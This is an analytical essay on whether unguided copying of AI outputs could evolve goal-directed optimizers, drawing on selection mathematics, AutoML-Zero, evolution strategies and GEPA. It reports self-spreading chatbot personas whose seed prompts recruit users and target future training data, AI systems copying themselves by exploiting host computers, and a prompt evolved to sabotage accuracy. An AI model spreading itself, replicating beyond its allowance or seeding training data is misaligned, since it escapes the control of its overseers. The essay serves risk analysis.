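# Could undirected selection over deployed AI outputs ever produce capable optimizers?

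## The question, its terms and the arithmetic of selection

AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents produce text, programs and invented characters in very large numbers. People and other programs copy some of these outputs widely and ignore most of the rest. In biology, billions of years of unequal copying produced animals that plan and pursue goals. Whether unequal copying could do something similar with AI outputs, without anyone guiding it, depends largely on how many variants there are, how faithfully they are copied, how large an advantage the better ones have, and how much skill the AI models have at the start.

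In one small case from 2025, some ChatGPT users found short "seed" prompts online. Pasting one into the chatbot often made it speak as a mystical persona. A persona is a recurring character, with its own style and stated aims, that a language model plays when prompted in a certain way. One of the stated aims was to bring about more such personas, and users helped by posting more seeds. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay based on a hand search through hundreds of Reddit accounts, reports that a few seeds tested on a later ChatGPT model produced this kind of persona about half the time.

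The seeds differ in wording, which is variation. A pasted seed keeps its wording and tends to produce a similar persona, which is heredity. Some seeds attract more reposts than others because of what they contain, which is differential copying. Where all three hold, the population shifts toward whatever leaves more copies, even without genes or anyone intending it.

A replicator is anything that people or machines copy and whose features affect how many copies they make. *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* (2026), following the biologist Richard Dawkins, allows a replicator to produce its copies "directly or indirectly". A seed prompt can do so only indirectly, through readers who copy it. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit user who had noticed this: "We are being used as copy and paste bots". The seed is also a deployed output, meaning anything an AI system in use produces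 that can persist and that others can copy, such as a post, a prompt, a piece of code or a persona description.

### Directed and undirected selection

Selection is directed when a person or program scores variants against a chosen goal and decides which ones to copy. It is undirected when some variants leave more copies than others without anyone setting the criterion or steering toward a result. The seeds undergo both kinds of selection. Users and their personas design and test them, according to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, and that step is directed. Readers then repost the seeds they like, which determines which ones spread widely on Reddit. Each reader has a reason for reposting, but none of them chose the overall criterion, so this step counts as undirected.

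The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made much the same distinction in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, where humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls the two conditions domesticated and feral in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, but he disagrees with the three about how close AI is to the feral condition.

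Both pairs of words conflate human help with selection and human help with reproduction, which can occur separately. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots on a two-by-two grid according to whether they receive each kind of help. Humans have to help make every copy of a seed prompt, but the selection among seeds can still be undirected. Conversely, a program could copy itself without help while an engineer culls the copies by test score.

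### What counts as an optimizer

Copying can spread a jingle as easily as a system that plans, so "optimizer" needs a definition that separates the two. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well, but only because its designer did the searching. Most organisms are closer to the cap than one might think. A plant relies on fixed responses that evolution found, whereas a human can work out a response to a situation that no ancestor met.

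This definition concerns what happens inside a system, and there are others. Evan Hubinger, in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described this version as very mechanistic. It is also awkward to apply to a persona or a prompt, which may have no internals that are convenient to inspect. *Accidental Optimizers* proposes testing a system from the outside by changing its conditions. For example, if AI players that survived selection on one video game are put into a different game, those that had merely landed on a trick suited to the first will tend to fail. A commenter objected that the verdict then depends on how wide a range of conditions the observer picks. That seems right, but the test is still usable if the observer states the range. *Optimisation*, an essay on the same confusion, contrasts bacteria that become resistant to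 an antibiotic with a hacker who finds a way into a secure system. Both get past a defense, but only the hacker could be expected to do well against a different kind of defense.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of why selection would favor systems that search, even though they are more complicated to build. Suppose a selection process can use P bits (units of selection, explained below) on a system that will face N different situations, each needing its own policy. If it uses them all on ready-made responses, each situation gets P/N bits. If it instead uses f(x) bits to build an internal search that contributes x bits in every situation, and the rest on ready-made responses, each situation gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits. As an example with invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and suppose a search that contributes 20 bits per situation takes 500 bits to build. With 10 situations, ready-made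 responses win, 100 bits to 70. With 100 situations, search wins, 25 bits to 10. The break-even point is 25 situations. Varied surroundings therefore favor optimizers in this model, which Hubinger and colleagues call simplified.

The same paper gives the main reason for doubt, which Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of reachability. Selection by small steps needs a path of variants along which results improve more or less continuously, but half of a search procedure may be useless. The problem applies fully to undirected selection, because no one is there to protect an intermediate that is promising but not yet useful.

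### Two meanings of "produce"

Selection might produce a capable optimizer by building an ability that did not exist before, as evolution did when it built brains, or by picking out a goal-directed disposition that a trained model can already show. In the second case, gradient descent has already done the hard part by producing the ability to plan and persuade, and selection only has to find the words that bring it out. Gradient descent is the training method that computes which small change to each of a network's internal numbers (its weights) would reduce the error.

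The seed prompts look like the second case. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that almost any large model will produce these personas fairly easily for a user who tries to get them. If so, the reposting spread a persona the models could already produce, without giving them any new ability.

In principle, we can tell whether selection built a behavior or only made it more common by running the unselected model many times and counting how often the behavior appears. If it appears once in a thousand runs, selection only had to raise its frequency. If it never appears, however many times we run the model, but appears reliably after selection, then selection built something new. This baseline count matters because evidence that selection made a behavior more common is often mistaken for evidence that selection built it.

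### Three routes for copies

Deployed outputs can leave copies by at least three routes. The first is as text, while the weights of every model stay fixed. Seeds spread this way, and so do "spores", the longer files that users keep to restore a particular persona. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists things an AI agent can pass on, including prompts, memories, tools and code, and ways these can vary, including rewriting and tool creation. The selection pressures it names include test scores, engagement and market performance.

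The second route is through training data. A developer gathers text from the internet, some of it written by earlier models, and trains the next model on it. Features the earlier outputs shared may then show up in the new model's habits. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* found that an explicit purpose of many of the persona enthusiasts' manifestos was to get their ideas into the next generation's training data.

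On the third route, the whole model is copied. Anyone can duplicate a model whose weights are public, then fine-tune it or merge it with another, and a model with enough access might duplicate itself. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. It adds that this self-copying is not yet a consequence of evolution, though it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

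The routes differ greatly in speed and accuracy. A user can repost a prompt within minutes, character for character. Training a new model takes months, and any one document is a tiny part of the training data. A model's weights can be copied exactly, but a copy does nothing until a person or program finds hardware to run it.

### Bits of selection

Selection can be measured in bits. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed finding the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then counting the halvings needed to reach that share. The second best of eight outcomes, an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is in the top quarter, which gives 2 bits. By the same rule, keeping the best fraction q of a population adds log2(1/q) bits, or 1 bit for the top half and 4 bits for the top sixteenth.

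Often selection takes the form of picking the single best of n attempts. One might expect the best of 16 to be worth the same 4 bits, but the best of 16 random draws falls outside the top sixteenth of all possible draws more than a third of the time. The usual formula for the gain is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). It comes from comparing two distributions. Place every possible output on a scale from 0 to 1 by quality rank. A single draw lands anywhere on the scale with equal probability, while the best of n lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density, taken over where the best draw lands, is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/n. For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83 nats, or about 2.6 bits.

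Many papers quoted the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as one. The 2024 paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Choosing the better output gives at most 1 bit however many draws one takes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when outputs rarely repeat. Among deployed outputs, a thousand reposts of the same few prompts therefore offer far less to choose from than a thousand different prompts would.

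Even at its best, the formula has steeply diminishing returns. Picking the best of 1,000 gives about 8.5 bits of selection, roughly three times as much as picking the best of 16, but takes about sixty times as many trials. Four successive rounds of best-of-16 use only 64 trials and add up to about 10.6 bits, provided that each winner's descendants vary enough to give the next round a real choice. Each round's bits are relative to the variants in that round. Sample efficiency is the improvement a method gets from each trial it evaluates, and by that measure heredity helps more than adding trials to a single round.

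How many bits a result requires depends on where the variants come from. Yudkowsky remarks that getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries. Hitting one particular string of 100 letters and spaces by random typing takes about 475 bits. If a language model would write something just as good once in a thousand attempts, finding it takes about 10 bits. The mutator is whatever generates the new variants, and it may be random error or a language model proposing considered changes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, made the same point in announcing the evolvable-AI paper when it said that such systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. A good mutator can make weak selection look powerful, though most of the result then comes from the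 training that made the mutator good.

### How fast a variant spreads

Fitness, for the purposes of this arithmetic, is the average number of working copies a variant leaves in the next generation. Let p be a variant's share of the population, f its fitness and F the average fitness of the whole population. The replicator equation, in its generation-by-generation form, is

p′ = p × f / F

where p′ is the share one generation later. In continuous time it becomes dp/dt = p(f − F). A variant gains ground exactly as long as it does better than average.

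Suppose one prompt in a million is a variant with a 10 percent advantage, so it leaves 1.1 copies for every 1 that the others leave. F is the same for every prompt, so it cancels out of the ratio of the variant to the rest, which grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The ratio starts at 1 to 999,999 and has to reach 1 to 1. That takes ln(999,999)/ln(1.1) = 13.82/0.0953, or about 145 generations. For the first 97, the variant stays below 1 percent of the population, where hardly anyone would notice it. A variant that leaves twice as many copies needs only 20 generations, and one with a 1 percent advantage needs nearly 1,400. The 145 generations take about five months if each is a day of reposting and 145 years if each is a yearly retraining of a model, so what ecosystem-scale selection could do in ten years depends heavily on the route.

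Going from one in a million to one in two amounts to about 19 bits, or less than 0.14 bits per generation. A breeder who keeps the top sixteenth gets 4 bits in one generation.

After t generations, each variant's share is proportional to its starting share times f^t, where f is its fitness. Beirami and colleagues give a formula of the same form for the ideal result of reinforcement learning that penalizes drift from the original model. In that formula, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times an exponential of its reward. The logarithm of fitness corresponds to reward, and the number of generations determines how strongly it counts. In both formulas, anything that starts at zero stays at zero, so selection by itself creates nothing new. It can make a rare disposition common, which is the second meaning of "produce". To produce something in the first sense,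 selection has to work repeatedly with a mutator, and each improvement has to survive long enough to serve as the base for the next.

The equation ignores luck, so it makes survival look more certain than it is. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* adapts the Moran process, a standard model of a finite population, for its simulations. In the Moran process, one individual dies at random at each step and a newborn replaces it, with a parent drawn in proportion to fitness. If the variant with the 10 percent advantage starts as a single copy, the odds are only 1.1 to 1 that any change in its numbers is an increase. In a large population, the chance that its line never dies out is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 percent. About ten out of eleven such improvements therefore disappear, whereas a breeder who recognized one could keep it.

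### When copying errors cancel an advantage

The calculation so far assumes perfect copies. Let u be the copying fidelity, the share of copies that keep the features on which selection acts, and let f count every working copy, whether or not it has kept them. If the faulty copies behave like ordinary members of the population, and ordinary members never turn into the variant by accident, the equation becomes

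p′ = p × f × u / F

and the variant spreads only while f × u is greater than F. For a rare variant with a 10 percent advantage, F is very nearly 1, so u has to exceed 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. At 90 percent fidelity the product is 0.99, and the better variant shrinks by 1 percent a generation until it is gone.

Clearing the threshold does not guarantee a takeover either. At 95 percent fidelity the variant grows at first, but the population average F rises as the variant spreads, and growth stops when F equals f × u. Here that happens at 45 percent of the population, so the variant never reaches half, which took 145 generations with perfect copying.

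Copying errors do the most damage to complicated designs. If an advantage depends on several parts, and each part has a 1 percent chance of being miscopied, a 10 percent edge can preserve a design with nine parts. With ten, only 90.4 percent of copies have every part intact, which is too few for the edge to make up the loss. A design with 100 necessary parts would need an error rate below about one in a thousand per part. A prompt that users paste verbatim easily meets that standard, but one that they retell in their own words probably does not, unless the reader or the model can fill in what the retelling left out.

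Fidelity also depends on what counts as the copy. The text of a seed prompt survives pasting intact, but the persona it is meant to produce appeared only about half the time in the trials that *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes. One person made those few attempts, so the figure is rough. If the persona's fidelity is 50 percent, it would need to leave more than twice as many copies as its average competitor to hold its share.

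## Evolved programs and networks compared with gradient training

Researchers have evolved computer programs since the 1980s. Computers count the trials, so these experiments show how many trials selection needs to build something. In every case below, an engineer wrote the scoring rule, so the selection is directed. Undirected selection should usually do worse, because its criteria are noisier and it loses most of its improvements to chance.

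### Genetic programming

Genetic programming, a way of breeding programs that John Koza popularized around 1990, starts with a population of random programs built from a short list of operations and inputs. The computer scores each program on a set of test cases, then picks parents for the next generation, favoring high scorers. It makes most children by crossover, which cuts a random piece out of each of two parents and swaps the pieces. For example, swapping the bracketed pieces of (x + 3) × y and x − (y × y) gives (y × y) × y and x − (x + 3), and the second always equals −3. Many children are useless in this way, and the scoring weeds them out. Mutation, which replaces a random piece of one parent with new random code, adds variety. The cycle repeats until a program solves the problem or the run reaches its limit.

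One problem in Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* is the 11-input multiplexer, a circuit that uses three inputs as an address to pick one of the other eight and copies that input to the output. There are 2,048 possible inputs and about 10^616 possible functions from those inputs to a yes or no. With a population of 4,000, one run found a perfect program in generation 9, after about 40,000 evaluations. The search was this fast because the score gives partial credit. A program that uses only part of the address correctly gets more cases right than a guess would. Koza and colleagues later evolved electrical circuits, some of which matched previously patented designs. Those runs took millions of evaluations, with populations in the hundreds of thousands.

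### AutoML-Zero

A multiplexer computes a fixed function, so it is closer to the bottle cap than to an optimizer. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used evolution to search for programs that learn, and such a program can itself be an optimizer.

Each candidate program in this Google project has three parts. Setup prepares a small memory, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn runs after the correct answer is available and may change the memory. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, such as addition, sine and matrix multiplication. The team chose operations that students typically learn by high school and left out derivatives, so a program that follows a gradient has to compute it from simpler operations.

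In the main experiment, every program started out empty. In each cycle, the computer drew 10 programs at random, copied the best one, usually with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population. The change could insert or remove an instruction, alter an instruction's argument, or rewrite a whole part of the program at random. In each test problem, the program had to tell apart shrunken images from two classes. The experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. *automl zero humies competition entry*, a submission by Real, Liang and colleagues for a prize in evolutionary computation, puts the number of programs in a single experiment at a trillion.

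Good programs are very rare in this space. In a simplified search for a program that fits straight-line data, random search found one acceptable program in 10 million, and evolution was five times as efficient. On harder tasks, acceptable programs can be as rare as one in a trillion, so finding one in a single step would take about 40 bits of selection. On those tasks, evolution can be tens of thousands of times faster than random search, according to Real and Liang (2020) in a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*. Being able to build on partial successes helps more on harder tasks.

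According to the blog post, the earliest useful programs were linear models, which take a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights written into the code as constants. Gradient descent appeared later as a way to learn the weights, at first with a fault that disappeared fairly quickly. Refinements followed, including adding noise to the inputs, rescaling gradients to a standard length, and making predictions with weights accumulated over the whole of training. On full-size images, the best program reached 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for a hand-designed two-layer neural network and 77.7 percent for a standard linear method.

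That program learns by gradient descent, but it is not a neural network. The paper's other well-known result, a two-layer neural network with backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients through several layers), came from a much easier search. The team allowed only the 14 operations such a network needs and fixed the length of each part in advance. The data came from small random "teacher" networks. With a single teacher, the evolved program stored the teacher's weights as constants. With 100 teachers that had different weights, constants no longer worked, and the search produced backpropagation. The toy model from Hubinger and colleagues predicts this pattern, since in it ready-made responses work better when there are few situations and search works better when there are many.

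So selection has produced an optimizer in the first sense of "produce", building an ability that no ancestor had. The optimizer is narrow, since it can only search for weights that reduce one kind of error. Its generality was also partly accidental. Some evolved programs computed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from the length of a vector that happened to have a suitable value on the small training images. These programs could fail badly on larger images until a researcher found the line of code and replaced it with a constant.

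The engineers also contributed a good deal besides the score. They supplied the loop that shows a program examples and then tests it on new ones, and they added four improvements to the search itself:

- exchanging programs between processors
- recognizing programs that behave identically
- using a second set of images
- stopping poor candidates early

In a simplified version of the experiment with 1,000 processes, plain evolution never beat a simple neural network in 30 runs, while evolution with all four improvements did so in about half. With 10 processes, even the improved version never succeeded in 100 runs. Nobody makes such improvements to the selection among deployed outputs.

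### Evolution and gradients on the same networks

AutoML-Zero evolved the learning procedure. A method called evolution strategies instead uses evolution in place of gradient descent to set the weights of a network whose design is fixed. It makes many copies of the network, adds a small random change to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network's weights toward the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

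Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and gradient steps make the successful ones more likely. On 51 Atari video games, evolution strategies trained on a billion frames per game, while the published results for A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, used 320 million. The two methods took about the same amount of computation, because evolution strategies doesn't calculate gradients, which saves roughly two thirds of the work on each trial. Evolution strategies did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. It needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C's final performance on most games.

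Results for simulated robots varied more. Evolution strategies needed about 7 times as many time steps as a gradient method to match it on a hopping robot and 8 times as many on a two-legged walker, but only 0.3 times as many on a swimmer. Evolution strategies are also easy to run across many machines, because each worker reports only one number per trial. One humanoid walking task took 11 hours on an 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

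A penalty of 3 to 10 times is surprisingly small for a blind method. Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning, the method it was compared with, also lacks the exact gradient. Nobody can compute exactly how a game's final score depends on the weights, so reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from the actions it happened to try. Salimans and colleagues show that, in the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the noise in that estimate grows with the number of actions in an episode, whereas the noise in evolution strategies does not. When a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, however, backpropagation gives the exact gradient for that text, so a blind method is at a much larger disadvantage.

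### Why blind perturbation scales badly

How much more depends on the number of weights, d. Suppose each trial adds a random change ε to the weights, with d independent components drawn from a standard normal distribution. The component of ε along the direction in which the score rises fastest, u, has a typical size of 1. The rest of ε is perpendicular to that direction and has d − 1 components of the same typical size, so its length is about √(d − 1).

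For small changes, the score rises in proportion to u, and nothing else about the trial affects it. After rescaling the scores, evolution strategies therefore averages the N trials with u as the weight of each:

estimate = (u₁ε₁ + u₂ε₂ + … + u_Nε_N) / N

The uphill part of this estimate is the average of u², which is 1. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so the average shrinks them by a factor of √N, to √((d − 1)/N). Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, derive the same two lengths. The alignment between the estimate and the true direction (the cosine of the angle between them) is then

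1/√(1 + (d − 1)/N) ≈ √(N/d)

when N is much smaller than d. With 10,000 trials and a billion weights, this is about 0.3 percent. To reach an alignment of even one half, the method would need about 330 million trials for every step.

Poor alignment would be harmless if moving sideways cost nothing. It does cost something wherever the score curves downward, as it does when disturbing a weight from its present value hurts. Suppose the slope is g and the score curves downward with equal strength λ in every direction. A step along the exact gradient then gains at most g²/(2λ). A blind step that moves a distance a uphill gains about

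ag − a²λd/(2N)

and the best choice of a makes this g²N/(2λd), or N/d of what the exact step gains. For 10,000 trials and a billion weights, that is one part in 100,000. Backpropagation costs about as much as three ordinary trials, so in this worst case the exact gradient is some 300 million times cheaper for the same progress.

The worst case assumes that all d directions affect the score. If only k independent directions do, the formula should use k instead of d. Salimans and colleagues give a simple example in which feeding a linear model every input twice doubles the number of weights but leaves the problem exactly as hard.

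### Fine-tuning with thirty trials

By the formula, 30 trials on a model with 7 billion weights give an alignment of less than 0.01 percent. Yet *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) successfully fine-tuned language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights using 30 trials per step. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that some of the models solved. PPO and GRPO are the two usual reinforcement learning methods, and the GRPO column is for groups of 30 answers.

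| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods had the same number of puzzle evaluations. In most cases evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of those evaluations to match reinforcement learning's final score, a reversal of the 2017 result. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* says that earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the result as overturning a long-held assumption. Even a population of 30 may be more than necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with two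 trials per step on a set of math problems and a question-sorting task. They trace much of the apparent need for 30 to how the scores are rescaled. With only two trials, the usual rescaling turns the two scores into plus one and minus one, however slight the difference between them.

Pretraining, the long first phase in which gradient descent teaches a model to predict text, seems to make this possible. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random changes to the weights of pretrained models and counted how often the result did better on a given task. The share that improved rose steadily with model size, and the improved copies tended to be worse at other tasks. Improved copies of large models were so common that Gan and Isola could drop step-by-step training. In one experiment they made 5,000 randomly changed copies, kept the best, and had those vote on each answer. Across a range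 of tasks, this approach with 50 voters mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies at equal training compute, though running 50 models for every answer takes a lot of compute.

They also reproduced the effect in a small network that continues curves. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 random changes to the weights brought the network close to continuing a straight line. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, some of the changed networks did it well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already so good that random changes could not improve it. Pretraining on varied data had produced weights from which small changes could reach many different skills.

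This looks like selection in the second sense, picking out what a trained model can nearly do already. Even the smallest Qwen model's jump from 0.1 to 14.4 percent does not show that evolution strategies created the ability to do arithmetic from scratch, because a model that can do the sums but writes its answers in the wrong form also scores close to zero. Gan and Isola found that the gains from their method and some of the methods they compared it with came partly from better formatting and partly from better reasoning.

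In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch with evolution strategies. They found that large populations were necessary, and used up to 1,048,576 trials per step. Their model ended with an error of 3.40 bits per character of text, slightly better than the 3.58 of a different kind of network that they trained with plain gradient descent. Both figures are poor, since well-trained large models get below 1. The experiment shows that blind search can start from random weights, but it needed about 35,000 times as many trials per step as the fine-tuning runs.

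If few directions matter, that would also help explain why small populations are enough, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. Dailey and colleagues found that partway through training, all 30 changed copies usually score worse than the model they came from, yet the model keeps improving. Random changes in a high-dimensional space have nearly the same length, so they do about the same amount of general damage. The differences between their scores still carry information about which directions are better. Averaging the 30 changes keeps that information and cancels much of the damage, and the resulting step is small enough to improve the model. The same thing happened in an untrained image network with 60,000 weights and 16 trials per step, so the effect does not require pretraining, at least on a small and easy problem.

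This counts against undirected selection, because the step that works is a weighted average of 30 random changes that each made the model worse, and a central program has to compute it. If people had copied the best of the 30 models, they would have replaced the parent with something worse, and if the parent had competed with its offspring, it would have won and nothing would have changed. Dailey and colleagues tried following only the best copy, after shrinking its change to the size of a normal step. That worked less well than averaging, and it too depends on someone knowing to shrink the change. With much smaller random changes, some copies did beat the parent, but evolution strategies then made far less progress because the differences were lost in noise. The success of small populations is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if model variants merely spread by being copied.

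### Parts that are useless alone

Another argument is that gradient training can reach designs that selection cannot, however many trials selection gets. On this view, natural selection spreads one change at a time, and each change has to be useful by itself. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so it could assemble a mechanism with several steps before any single step is useful. If so, it would avoid the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

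The number of simultaneous changes is a weak point in this argument. A single mutation in AutoML-Zero can rewrite the whole Learn part, and evolution strategies changes every weight in every trial. Gradient descent computes the change to each weight as if the others would stay fixed. If a part has no effect while its partner is missing, its gradient is zero, and gradient descent does not change it.

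Gradient descent is very good at developing two interdependent parts together, but it too gets stuck when many parts all depend on one another, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a mechanism's output is the product of k parts, a₁ × a₂ × … × a_k, the target is 1, and the error is ½(1 − output)². If two or more parts start at exactly zero, gradient descent never changes any of them. If all the parts start at 0.01, each one at first grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. Two parts then take about 5 units of time to reach full size, three take about 100, four take about 5,000 and five take more than 300,000. The problem is easier in a real network, which starts with thousands of random units, because some combinations of them will partly work by luck.

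One way evolution can get around this problem is through intermediate versions that are useful themselves. In AutoML-Zero, a linear model with fixed weights was useful before any learning existed, and faulty gradient descent was useful before it was repaired. Digital organisms in the Avida system similarly reached a complicated function through simpler ones that were also rewarded. AutoML-Zero's programs also carried instructions that did nothing, and the team deliberately let such variants stay in the population because a later mutation might make the difference matter. But these routes have limits, and Real and colleagues note that their system would have to discover each layer of a deeper network independently.

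The remaining argument is that gradient descent can use very small benefits. If both parts of the earlier two-part mechanism are at 0.01 and fitness is 1 plus the output, a mutation that doubles one part raises fitness from 1.0001 to 1.0002. Gradient descent follows a slope like this every time, but selection that starts from a single mutant usually loses it. In a large population, the chance that the mutant's line lasts is about 1 in 10,000 in the Moran process, and about 1 in 5,000 by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's classic approximation, which assumes that the whole population reproduces at once. A breeder with enough test cases could detect such a small difference and keep the mutant, but readers deciding what to repost would not notice it.

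## Prompts and code evolved by language models

A language model wastes fewer trials than random mutation because it reads the current version of a prompt or program before revising it. Deployed outputs change in a way closer to this than to random mutation, since people and chatbots also revise prompts and code on purpose before passing them on. In nearly every experiment below, however, an engineer still supplies the score.

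### How GEPA evolves a prompt

EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, both from 2023, bred populations of prompts with a language model as the mutator. Promptbreeder also evolved the instructions that told the model how to mutate. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, gives the mutator much more to read. It works on systems that call a language model at one or more steps, each with its own prompt, and it leaves the model's weights alone. The pool of candidates starts with a single system, whose prompts are very plain. Each round then goes as follows:

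1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool and runs it on three training tasks. It records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the grader's comments, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that a search missed.
2. A language model reads this record along with the prompt for one step, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call this reflective mutation.
3. GEPA runs the revised system on the same three tasks and discards it unless the score improves.
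4. If the revision survives, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set, up to 300 tasks, and adds it to the pool.

GEPA picks parents in a way that keeps the pool varied. For each validation task, it records which candidates have the best score so far. It drops any of these candidates if another does at least as well on every task and better on some. It then draws a parent from the remaining leaders, with a probability proportional to the number of tasks each one leads. A candidate that is mediocre overall can therefore still have descendants if it solves a task that no other candidate solves. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

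GEPA can also merge two candidates that share an ancestor but have improved different steps, taking the improved prompt for each step. Merging raised the average score by about 1 point with one model and lowered it by more than 2 with another. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) compared about 2,200 candidates and found that, step for step, reflective mutation did better than merging on all three tasks and with both models.

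One of the evolved prompts is for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. The original prompt for writing the second search query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The evolved version explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question asks about, and that the second should look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. In one of its examples, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region. A person who had done the task a few dozen times could have written similar advice.

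### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that evolution strategies also beat on Countdown. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one complete attempt and its result. The table gives scores for Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
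| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence about a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
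| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average is 6 points higher than GRPO's. AIME is the exception, perhaps because a model that fails a hard math problem usually lacks skill, which advice can't supply. GRPO gained only 1 point on HotpotQA and lost 1 on IFBench, which accounts for part of GEPA's lead. The figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678.

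GEPA used most of its rollouts to choose between candidate prompts. It needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts and used the rest for validation. Over a whole run, it called the language model to write a new prompt only 17 to 92 times.

Evolved prompts can also improve models other than the one they evolved on. Prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The method works for bad goals too. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76 to 10 percent, mainly by adding trivia about honey and dolphins around the formatting instructions.

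### Less favorable results in 2026

With stronger models and harder tasks, the gains have been much smaller. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used GEPA and three rival methods to try to improve agents running on GPT-5.4, a far more capable model. It tested two agent designs, each on banking tasks and on programming tasks. GEPA changed the four scores by +0.8, −0.8, +2.7 and −1.8 points. These changes are hard to distinguish from no effect, given how much the scores varied between runs. Two of the rival methods, which put more emphasis on re-engineering the agent, gained between 1.8 and 6.6 points. All sixteen evolved agents solved some tasks that the original agent never had, but no longer solved others that it had.

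*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on two successive sets of terminal tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly by adding named lessons about particular tasks. It appeared to hardcode details from the first set, and performance on other tasks suffered. A variant of GEPA that could also edit the agent's code produced no valid candidates in the first phase.

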